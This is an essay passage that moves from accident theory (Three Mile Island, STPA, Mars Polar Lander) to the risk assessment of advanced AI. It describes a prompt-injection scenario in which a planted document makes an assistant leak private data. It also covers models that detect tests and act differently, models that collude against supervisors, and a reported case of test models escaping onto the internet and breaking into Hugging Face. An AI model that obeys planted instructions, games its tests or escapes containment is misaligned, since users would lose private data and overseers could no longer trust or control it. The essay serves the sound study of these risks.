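Perrow's own article contains good evidence for this view. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the fault before the core was damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, then urged the company to warn its other customers. Their memo went from office to office for months. When someone asked the manager responsible about it at a water cooler, he answered vaguely that there was no problem, and the company sent no warning until after Three Mile Island.

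Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight. American utilities sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and nobody could have acted on them all. This is a fair defense of people who overlook one report among thousands, but the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had already picked out the important one.

He has a better argument about what the warning should have said. Some of the company's experts feared that leaving the injection on would overfill the pressurizer, and the instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant, so the company had to revise them. But Hopkins has the stronger case on this accident, because the operators would not have needed perfect instructions if the light had shown the valve's actual position. The plant had installed that light after an earlier valve failure, and had chosen a cheap version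 that showed only the command sent to the valve.

### Organizations that seemed to manage

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed likely to have disasters but had avoided them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started with the US Navy's large aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. They held a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations said they faced similar challenges. The researchers knew too little about such work to write useful questionnaires, so they relied on intensive case studies.

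They called these high-reliability organizations because they run hazardous operations with far fewer serious failures than expected. The staff trained constantly and checked each other's work. On a carrier, a second crew member watched many of the tasks done by one person. Carriers also had 20 kinds of communication device, including telephones that needed no outside power, so a warning could still get through if one device failed.

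Senior people made the decisions during routine work, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes this as the group's answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. Leaders settle the principles in advance and can then let people decide on the spot.

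The way the researchers chose their cases makes it hard to know how much these practices help. Suppose 100 chemical plants all train their staff equally well, and each has an even chance of getting through a decade without a serious accident. Researchers who visit only the 50 or so lucky plants will find good training at every one, and may conclude that the training explains the good records. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still starts with organizations that people already consider reliable, or think should be reliable.

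The standard for calling an organization highly reliable was also loose. Roberts once proposed counting how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous operation could fail at any second, so even one with daily deaths might pass. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity, and they say the rate for aircraft carrier landings is fairly high.

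Leveson and colleagues also argue that these organizations had unusually manageable work. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, which makes the system loosely coupled. Researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when officers could postpone flights in bad weather. A sailor can safely abort a landing because there is usually little other traffic near the ship, whereas pilots who abandoned landings at busy airports have come too close to aircraft taking off on another runway. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote that people in high-reliability organizations knew "almost everything technical" about their work, which was never true of the Shuttle.

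This objection does not apply to Diablo Canyon, since a reactor is Perrow's standard example of a complex, tightly coupled system. But the plant only began commercial operation in 1985, so it had almost no record when the research started. Its two reactors have run for about 80 reactor-years without a core melt. By the 3-in-n rule, that shows only that their rate of core melts is probably below 1 in 27 per reactor-year. The practices the Berkeley group found are sensible and probably worth copying, but the research does not show that they are enough.

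### Sagan's nuclear near misses

Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear weapons system because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or unauthorized launch, and he expected its record to support the high-reliability researchers. He searched military records for close calls and looked at how the organizations had responded to them.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

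Another case involved a backup for a missile-warning radar. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If the bomber had hit the radar station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, which is what it would have expected in a real attack.

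Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added two points that Perrow acknowledges having underplayed: people in large organizations have limited time and understanding, and each unit protects its own interests. As a result, people often learned nothing from an accident or drew the wrong lesson.

Leveson and colleagues point out that the same close calls could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defenses worked. Two of the outcomes look more like luck, because no safeguard kept the burning bomber away from the radar station, and the pilots at Volk Field stopped because one officer improvised. But the bombs' designers had intended that a crash should not cause a nuclear explosion, and that defense worked at Thule, where the conventional explosives went off without causing one. Sagan's sample is also biased in the opposite direction from the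 Berkeley group's, since he was looking for near misses and had no count of the alarms that people had handled well.

### Can Perrow's theory be wrong?

Perrow's theory applies to few accidents. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) claimed that Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger had borne out his warnings "perfectly", but Perrow himself says that none of them was truly a normal accident. He thinks people caused all three through large, avoidable mistakes. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory's concepts are too poorly defined to show which accidents it covers. He also argues that Three Mile Island, the theory's main example, was not a normal accident.

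The chart is also difficult to test. Leveson and colleagues note that airliners are in its most dangerous quarter but rarely crash, while mining is in a safer part and has killed many people. Perrow could accept both facts, because the chart is meant to predict only system accidents, and a roof collapse in a mine is usually a simple failure. However, he admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' complexity and coupling from how often they had accidents, in which case the chart would be partly based on the facts it is meant to predict.

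Silvast and Kelman conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (2013) that no evidence seems able to refute Normal Accidents theory. A long safe record does not rule out an accident tomorrow, and analysts can make a given accident count or not by changing how they define the system's boundaries. They would still teach the theory, because people keep building dangerous systems as if they don't believe it.

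Perrow once made a forecast that could have been proved wrong. In 1981 he counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors, and he expected about 16 more in the next five years, or 400 reactor-years. No American reactor has had a core melt since then, which is evidence against the forecast if it is read as a prediction of meltdowns. But Perrow did not define "near accident" exactly, so someone defending the forecast could probably find 16 events that qualify.

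### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson thinks Perrow identified two real dangers but was wrong to treat them as fixed features of an industry. Figures in his own article support her view. He writes that the steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 minutes for one competing design and 30 for another. All of these plants made electricity by fission, but operators at some had about ten times longer to respond. A designer can loosen the coupling, usually with some loss of efficiency.

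Dulac and colleagues say that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does make systems more complex. This is a little unfair, because Perrow also recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, though he was much less hopeful that their owners would do it.

Leveson (2004) also rejects the usual picture of an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. She says this picture works for accidents caused by broken parts and for fairly simple systems, but is inadequate for many newer ones. She instead treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organization, has to keep a process within safe limits. It sends commands, receives information about their effects, and acts according to its model of the process. If that model is wrong, a reasonable command can cause a disaster.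 At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators reduced the cooling because they believed the valve was closed and the core was full of water.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how an accident can happen when nothing has broken. The spacecraft was due to land in December 1999. It was meant to slow itself with engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. NASA never heard from it after it began its descent. Investigators had no data from the landing, but they found a very likely cause.

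When the legs unfolded, high above the surface, the jolt could make the sensors send a brief false signal. Engineers knew about this and considered it normal, but the written requirements for the software did not mention it. The software stored the signal. At a height of about 40 meters it began checking for touchdown, found the stored signal and shut off the engines. The lander was then descending at about 13 meters per second, and gravity on Mars adds about 3.7 meters per second every second, so it would have hit the ground at:

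√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 meters per second

The lander came down at about nine times its intended landing speed. Its legs, sensors, engines and software had all done what their specifications required, so more reliable parts would not have saved it.

### A hazard analysis of train doors

Leveson designed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems before they cause an accident. A train's automatic doors are a simple example.

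The analyst starts with the losses to prevent, in this case deaths and injuries, and the conditions that could lead to them. Passengers could fall from an open door, or be unable to leave during a fire. Next, the analyst draws the control loop. A computer sends commands to the door motors, and sensors tell it how fast the train is moving and whether there is a platform beside it. The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to open the doors, they might be:

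| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The train has stopped and is full of smoke, but the doors stay shut |
| Given when it is dangerous | The doors open on the side with no platform |
| Given too early or too late | The doors open before the train has stopped |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The doors stay open as the train pulls away |

The table already shows a conflict. A rule that the doors may open only at a platform would protect passengers on an ordinary day but trap them if the train caught fire in a tunnel. The designers could add an emergency release that works anywhere once the train has stopped.

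Finally, the analyst asks why the computer might give each unsafe command. Suppose the computer calculates the train's speed from how fast the wheels are turning. On wet rails, the brakes can lock the wheels, so they slide without turning. The sensor correctly detects that the wheels have stopped, but the computer then registers the train as stopped and opens the doors while it is still moving at 30 miles an hour. The designers could prevent this by also measuring the train's speed over the ground.

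A list of component failures would probably miss the sliding wheels, because no component has failed. But STPA also depends on someone thinking of wet rails. Like NASA's Critical Items List, it gives no probabilities for ranking the problems it finds. Leveson's broader theory is about as hard to refute as Perrow's, because after any accident an investigator can say that someone or something failed to keep the system within safe limits. The better test is whether analysts using her method find dangers that others have missed.

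### What "inevitable" can mean

Calling an accident inevitable can mean that it will certainly happen if people wait long enough. If the chance of an accident is p in every reactor-year, the chance of at least one in n reactor-years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one accident approaches 100% as n grows, however small p is, but this may take a very long time. If 400 reactors run for 50 years and p is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one accident is 86%. If p is 1 in a million, it is only 2%. An accident is inevitable in both cases if the reactors run for long enough, but people should expect one within the 50 years only in the first case.

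People could use a dangerous technology forever without a disaster becoming certain, if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of a disaster in its first decade, and engineers halve the chance in every decade after that. The chance that it will ever have a disaster is then less than 20%, and it is lower still if people eventually stop using the technology.

Accidents can be inevitable without being frequent. Perrow's 1981 forecast suggested that they would be frequent, but he later described system accidents as rare, and catastrophes as rarer still. He cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal. None was, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a large population nearby and no warning.

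The weakest meaning of "inevitable" is that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. This is surely true, but it applies to dams and bakeries as well as reactors. The remaining risk is a good reason to prepare for accidents that nobody has predicted. As Dulac and colleagues point out, shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink.

Inevitable accidents are not enough reason to give up a technology, and Perrow did not treat them as one. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons but keeping airliners and chemical plants, although he had placed all four in the same quarter of his chart. He distinguished between them by how many people an accident could kill and what society could use instead.

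## Do the methods of safety engineering work for advanced AI?

Perrow had decades of operating history to draw on when he chose which technologies to keep, but developers of advanced AI have to judge systems that are only months old. To help them, researchers have tried to adapt the methods that engineers use for reactors and aircraft. The methods for finding hazards work fairly well for AI, but those for calculating the probability of a disaster work badly because most of the numbers they need do not exist.

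### What engineers can no longer assume

An analyst can estimate how often a reactor loses emergency power because a generator is a separate part with its own failure record. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, has no such parts. It computes every answer using billions of numbers in combination, and nobody can give a failure rate for one group of them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing such a system to modeling a controller whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

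Developers also train a model instead of writing its behavior, adjusting its numbers until it does well on a very large set of examples. They therefore have no complete blueprint of its internal logic, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). After NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, investigators could read its software and find the fault that had probably shut off the engines, but nobody can yet read a trained model that way.

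Testing is less informative too, because a model may detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut the exhaust fumes only while they were running. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it. The 3-in-n rule assumes that tests resemble real use. If a model can tell them apart, 30,000 tests without a failure may show very little about the next 30,000 uses.

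Finally, developers replace their AI models every few months. Downer argued that airliners became safe through many flights and slow changes in design. AI has the equivalent of many flights, since a popular chatbot answers millions of questions a day. If three million answers pass without a particular kind of failure, its rate is probably below one in a million. Rocket builders could not establish a rate that low in a decade of launches. But this method works only for failures that somebody would notice, and the next version of the model may behave differently.

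*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and address AI built for narrow tasks. Safety standards usually start from a product's intended use, but the developer of a general-purpose model also has to consider how people might misuse it.

### Following one harm from start to finish

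Wisakanto's team kept the basic logic of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but changed how assessors identify accident sequences. An assessor lists what the system can do, what it knows and what it can reach, rather than which parts can break, and asks what harm each feature would allow if it were as strong as it could plausibly become. The assessor then works forwards from features to harms and backwards from harms to features, much as in event tree and fault tree analysis.

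The method also covers harm from a system that works well. An AI system that plans skillfully can do damage by carrying out a bad plan, whereas a fault tree for a cooling pump does not need to include harm caused by the pump working too well.

One of the team's examples is an AI assistant that answers questions from a library of documents. An outsider slips in a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question, obeys the instructions and sends private data to the outsider. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column gives the evidence a company might have for each:

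| Step | Figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tries to plant a document | 5 times a year | Incident reports, which miss many attempts |
| The document gets into the library | 1 in 5 | Tests of the methods the company knows about |
| The assistant retrieves it | 1 in 2 | The company's own usage records |
| The assistant obeys it | 1 in 10 | Tests of the current version with known tricks |
| Nothing blocks the outgoing data | 1 in 5 | Tests of the filter by itself |

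Multiplying the figures gives the expected number of leaks:

5 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years

Only the retrieval figure has evidence comparable to a generator's failure record. The others depend on what the attacker does. A storm can defeat several safeguards at once, but an attacker can also study them beforehand. Someone who can practice on the same product will send only a document that works, so the 1 in 10 chance rises to nearly 1. If the filter is a similar AI model, a document that fooled the assistant may well fool the filter too, perhaps 4 times in 5. With both changes, the company should expect a leak every two and a half years, 40 times as often as before.

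For these reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands, such as powers of ten, rather than exact probabilities. If each of the five figures could be about three times too high or too low, the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 13, even though the errors would partly cancel. Bands present the estimate honestly, but the answer might lie anywhere between one leak every eight years and one every 1,300.

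Leaks of private data are also one of the easier cases, because they happen often enough for companies to compare their estimates with actual leaks. For an AI system that helps someone start an epidemic, the first row of the table would be based on almost no past cases.

### Checking estimates against events that have not happened

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent account of what remains unsolved, based on a workshop of 22 experts. It describes the adapted form of PRA as robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent endorsement. The rest of the paper is much more cautious.

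Validation is probably the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, and Rasmussen's estimate for core melts could eventually be compared with a record of three accidents. The AI catastrophes that analysts worry about have not happened, and the estimates are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking single steps of the risk model instead. Researchers can give some novice hackers access to an AI model, compare their results with those of novices who work without it, and see whether the difference matches the figure in the risk model. The same kind of check on a reactor risk model would have caught a bad estimate of how often a generator starts, but not the omission of a flood.

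Analysts also have trouble accounting for links between a risk model's inputs. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Adding detail to a model can make it less trustworthy, because somebody has to guess a number for each new link.

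Experts supply many of the guesses, and few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons well. Some researchers have asked language models to play the experts. The models' answers can correlate well with those of human experts, but human experts disagree widely with one another, so the correlation doesn't show that the answers are right. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular. If the two systems learned from similar data, they may share blind spots, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared mistakes.

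AI risk models, like reactor assessments, leave out scenarios, so workshop participants thought many current estimates were best read as lower bounds. Developers also replace AI models quickly, so a study as slow as Rasmussen's, which took 60 people three years, would describe a model long since replaced.

Even so, the estimates can be useful for comparing safeguards. Two risk models may give different figures for the expected damage from cyberattacks but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models and looking for conclusions they share. Defenders of reactor assessments made the same argument and could cite Three Mile Island as evidence, but nothing comparable has yet tested the rankings of AI safeguards.

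### Guarantees as well as probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that people in all five fields combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely an accident seems. A reactor designer, for example, must estimate core damage frequency and also show that the safety systems still work after any single failure.

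Touzet and colleagues propose a similar combination for AI. Developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Developers would also have to provide a guarantee against the very worst outcomes. Such a guarantee is difficult to give for systems whose logic nobody fully understands, so they want more research on AI that developers can prove is safe.

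For now, developers can give firmer guarantees about a model's surroundings than about the model itself. A company can show that a computer has no network connection, or that an account cannot make payments, without knowing how the model using it reasons. These restrictions provide protection, but customers want AI systems that can use networks and accounts, and software barriers have flaws.

### Hazard analysis without failure rates

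Leveson's STPA looks for commands that could be dangerous, as in the train door example. It is easier than PRA to apply to AI because it needs no failure rates. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) for research on the company's confidential code.

Mylius's goal was to prevent the code from leaving the company. He took a list of 18 hazards, mapped the people and programs that controlled the agent, and looked for dangerous commands, such as an order to shut the agent down that came too late. He then asked why a team that had seen the agent try to send out data might delay shutting it down. In his scenario, the company is in a hurry to finish important research, the team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff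 do not have the authority to insist on a shutdown.

No equipment fails in this scenario, and testing the AI model would not reveal the problem. NASA had a similar weakness when the Shuttle program controlled its own safety staff's budget. In another scenario, a software bug causes a command to fail and no signal reports the failure, a problem much like that of the valve light at Three Mile Island. The faults that destroyed Shuttles and reactors are evidently possible at an AI company too, and STPA is a reasonable way to look for them.

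It is less clear how much better STPA is than other methods. Mylius found causes that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario had not spelled out, but that argument was not meant to be complete. He did not have a second team analyze the scenario without STPA, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same things. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. That is a useful result for little effort, but the engineers were studying the reliability of Google's services and judged the benefit in hindsight.

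It is also much harder for an analyst to list the ways a capable AI system might get around a rule than the ways a train's wheels might mislead a speed sensor, because wheels obey known physics.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a claim, such as "this system is safe for answering customers' questions". Whoever writes the case breaks that claim into smaller ones, for instance that the company has prevented each of the losses it is worried about, and keeps dividing until each claim can be supported directly with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection. Mylius shows how the losses, hazards and commands in an STPA could provide the successive levels of claims.

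He examined a published example, *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025). Its main claim is that a hypothetical AI agent will not leak its company's data. The evidence comes from a trial in which testers try to make a model steal data in a copy of the workplace. For that evidence to support the claim, the company has to show that the testers brought out the model's full abilities, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the trial, and that its estimate leaves enough room for error.

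Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of those three supporting claims, and they are independent. The reviewer can then be only 73% confident in the whole argument:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The chance of a leak may be lower than 27%, since the data might stay safe even if the argument is wrong. But the figure shows that a safety case can look thorough and still provide far less confidence than a possible catastrophe would require.

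Wisakanto and colleagues also object that safety-case writers who want a favorable conclusion may define the system's use so narrowly that the worst dangers fall outside it. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft shows how badly a safety case can go wrong. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

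When a safety argument is written down, critics can at least see which claim to attack. A safety case is therefore more useful when outsiders can read it, and they could not read most of NASA's review of the Orion heat shield. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases should use risk models as evidence rather than replace them, because arguing that a system is safe is a poor way to discover how it might be dangerous. This seems right, since an author who has already decided what to prove is unlikely to be the best person to look for counterexamples.

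### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Several AI companies now say they rely on defense in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether alignment techniques, which aim to make an AI system behave as people intend, are different enough from one another to work as layers of such a defense.

Their starting point is the arithmetic of redundancy. One technique that fails 1 time in 100 leaves a risk of 1 in 100. Ten worse techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together only 1 time in 10 billion, if their failures were independent. But if even 10% of each technique's failures are shared with all the others, the beta-factor model gives a combined risk of:

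(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

Ten layers with a 10% overlap are therefore no better than the single technique that fails 1 time in 100.

Dung and Mai listed seven conditions that might defeat an alignment technique. Safety might cost more performance than developers are willing to give up, or a model's abilities might jump suddenly. A model might pretend to be aligned from early in its training, or cooperate with other models against their supervisors. Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make it behave badly in general. Checking an answer might turn out to be no easier than producing one. Lastly, a model might learn good behavior in training but apply it wrongly elsewhere. They then judged which of these conditions threaten each of seven techniques:

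| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI system rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, plus 1 unclear |
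| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, plus 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AI systems, and a new system learns from the result | 2 to 4 |

(The range for iterated amplification reflects a disagreement between Dung and Mai's table and their text.)

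All five conditions that could make human feedback fail could also make AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail. Adding either of them to human feedback may make failures less frequent, but the combination is still vulnerable to all five conditions. These three techniques are also the cheapest to use with today's models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification are vulnerable to fewer of the conditions but would probably produce less capable systems, so competing companies have little reason to choose them.

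Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, since only one condition, good behavior that generalizes wrongly, clearly threatens both. That may be too hopeful. A model that deceives its developers, which threatens representation engineering, might also cooperate with another model against them, which threatens debate. Both techniques would then fail at once, for different reasons. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in the most capable models.

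The table records the considered judgment of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who describe it as exploratory. It shows where techniques might fail together but not how often they would, so nobody can use it to calculate β. It also omits protections that work outside training, such as monitoring a system in use. Those may be the most valuable layers to add because they differ most from the rest, as the lunar lander's simple hoist differs from its elevator.

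### Capability thresholds and numerical limits

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks built on capability thresholds. A company describes a dangerous ability in advance and promises to take steps, such as tighter security or a pause, if its tests find that ability in a model. The main advantage is that the company can run the tests before release, without estimating the probability of a disaster.

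However, an ability is closer to a hazard than to a risk. Whether a model that can find software flaws does harm depends on who uses it, how many attackers there are and how quickly their targets fix the flaws. Tests can also miss abilities, so a model may be able to do more than its tests show. The wording of the thresholds is also open to argument. Some refer to "meaningful uplift", or significant help, for a person trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues say the phrase identifies the right danger but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

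Numerical limits would be more precise. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, already uses numbers to define catastrophic risk. Jackson and colleagues summarize the definition as events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, though the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. These numbers set a threshold for severity. The law requires developers to assess such risks but doesn't set an acceptable probability for them.

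Britain's limit for accidents killing 50 or more people is a probability, 1 in 5,000 a year. A government could use the same figure for AI, but it would have to decide what the limit applies to. If it applied to each model, and 20 models just met it, the total risk would be 1 in 250 a year. If it applied to the whole industry, somebody would have to divide the allowed risk among competing companies. The British limit was also set for accidents at a single site, whereas people all over the world can use, copy or be harmed by the same AI model.

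A company also could not show from experience that it met the limit. By the 3-in-n rule, that would take about 15,000 years of operation without such an accident, and a version used for six months contributes only half a year. The company would have to rely on a risk model instead. Its estimate would have to be unlikely to understate the risk, but current risk models tend to leave things out, which can make their estimates too low.

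Better data would help with these problems, but data cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues leave that decision to democratic deliberation, which has barely begun. Reactor regulators adopted their safety goals in 1986, after almost 30 years of commercial nuclear power and one partial meltdown. A government could set a provisional limit for AI sooner and tighten it later, but it would currently have no reliable way to tell whether a company was complying.

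## Can advanced AI be made acceptably safe?

No one can reliably measure the risk from advanced AI, so people have to judge it from arguments and from what has already gone wrong. The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, or AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. They compare controlling it to building space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers, and conclude that it combines the worst difficulties of all three. Critics have a serious reply to each of the book's main premises.

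### Only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would be unable to correct a superintelligence, much as engineers can't repair a burst pipe on a probe halfway to Mars. They argue that a system able to take control from people could also stop them from correcting it. Yudkowsky had already written in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". NASA landed other spacecraft on Mars after losing the Mars Polar Lander, but on this view nobody would be left to try again after such a failure with superintelligence.

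The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI safety will depend on a single try. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them. Organizations are even slower to trust new software where mistakes could do serious harm. A robot that stole paperclips when sent to buy them would be withdrawn for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. If they are right, AI will fail in many small ways first, and engineers can study each failure.

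How much those early failures help depends on whether they resemble the later, dangerous ones. Suppose a very capable system would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Suppose also that 80% of the faults that could cause it appear first in weaker systems, and that engineers fix 90% of those. The remaining risk is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.028, or about 1 in 36

Even if engineers fixed every fault they saw, the risk would still be 1 in 50, because a fifth of the faults would first appear in the dangerous system. These figures are invented, but the two sides disagree mostly about the 80%, the share of faults that would appear earlier.

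Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving misalignment a lower priority because it is speculative in this sense. The asteroid example arguably supports the objection, since astronomers responded to the 2% by watching more closely. They also knew that they would have an answer years before 2032, whereas nobody knows whether research on misalignment will settle the matter before somebody builds a system capable of causing such a disaster.

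### Tests that differ from the real thing

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains the second premise with the Mars Polar Lander. Until a spacecraft enters the Martian atmosphere, its engineers have only approximated the conditions it will meet there. Similarly, an AI system in a test does not have the power to escape human control. If a later system has that power, it will be in a situation that no test has safely reproduced.

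AI developers do have some advantages over the builders of space probes. They can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and compare the results. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work and examine a model's internal computations, though researchers still understand those computations poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard deception by an AI system as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

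In 2026, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack the computers around it during a difficult task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT customers get. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it also means that the same model can behave very differently in different settings, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares distrust tests.

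### Building without a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers, who grow their models through training, have no theory comparable to those that rocket and nuclear engineers use to make predictions. Rocket engineers can calculate a path to a planet that nobody has visited, and the engineers who cut EBR-II's cooling could predict how far the sodium would warm.

Their comparison with reactors is about how quickly AI could improve. A chain reaction is manageable below one dollar of reactivity and almost uncontrollable above it. AI systems that do AI research might speed up their own improvement in a similar way, and nobody can calculate whether such a threshold exists or where it is. The comparison with computer security is that a very capable AI system could search its own safeguards for gaps, as a human attacker would.

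Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can control a system without fully understanding it. They also expect AI to take over AI research gradually. They recommend giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that stop it at a set limit. These controls would prevent many accidents, but attackers search for gaps in such safeguards. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

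### Competition and the safety margin

Engineers make up for what they do not know by adding a safety margin, which takes time and money. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI companies will not add one because they fear that a rival will overtake them.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such races are common, but say that regulation has ended many of them. Steamboat, mining, meatpacking and early aviation companies all neglected safety until regulators made them bear more of the cost. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media is a counterexample, partly because it is hard to prove a product caused a particular harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis and worry less about races to develop AI than about races to use it.

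Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided some evidence for the pessimists. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change has a real justification, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one go ahead. But a promise that lapses in a close race gives no protection when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. NASA's waivers for critical items had the same weakness.

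These four premises make a good case that controlling superintelligence would be extremely hard. They do not show that everyone would die. For that to happen, the system would also have to acquire goals incompatible with human survival and be able to defeat all opposition. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says that the book's case depends on unresolved questions.

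### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products, and the company intended to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

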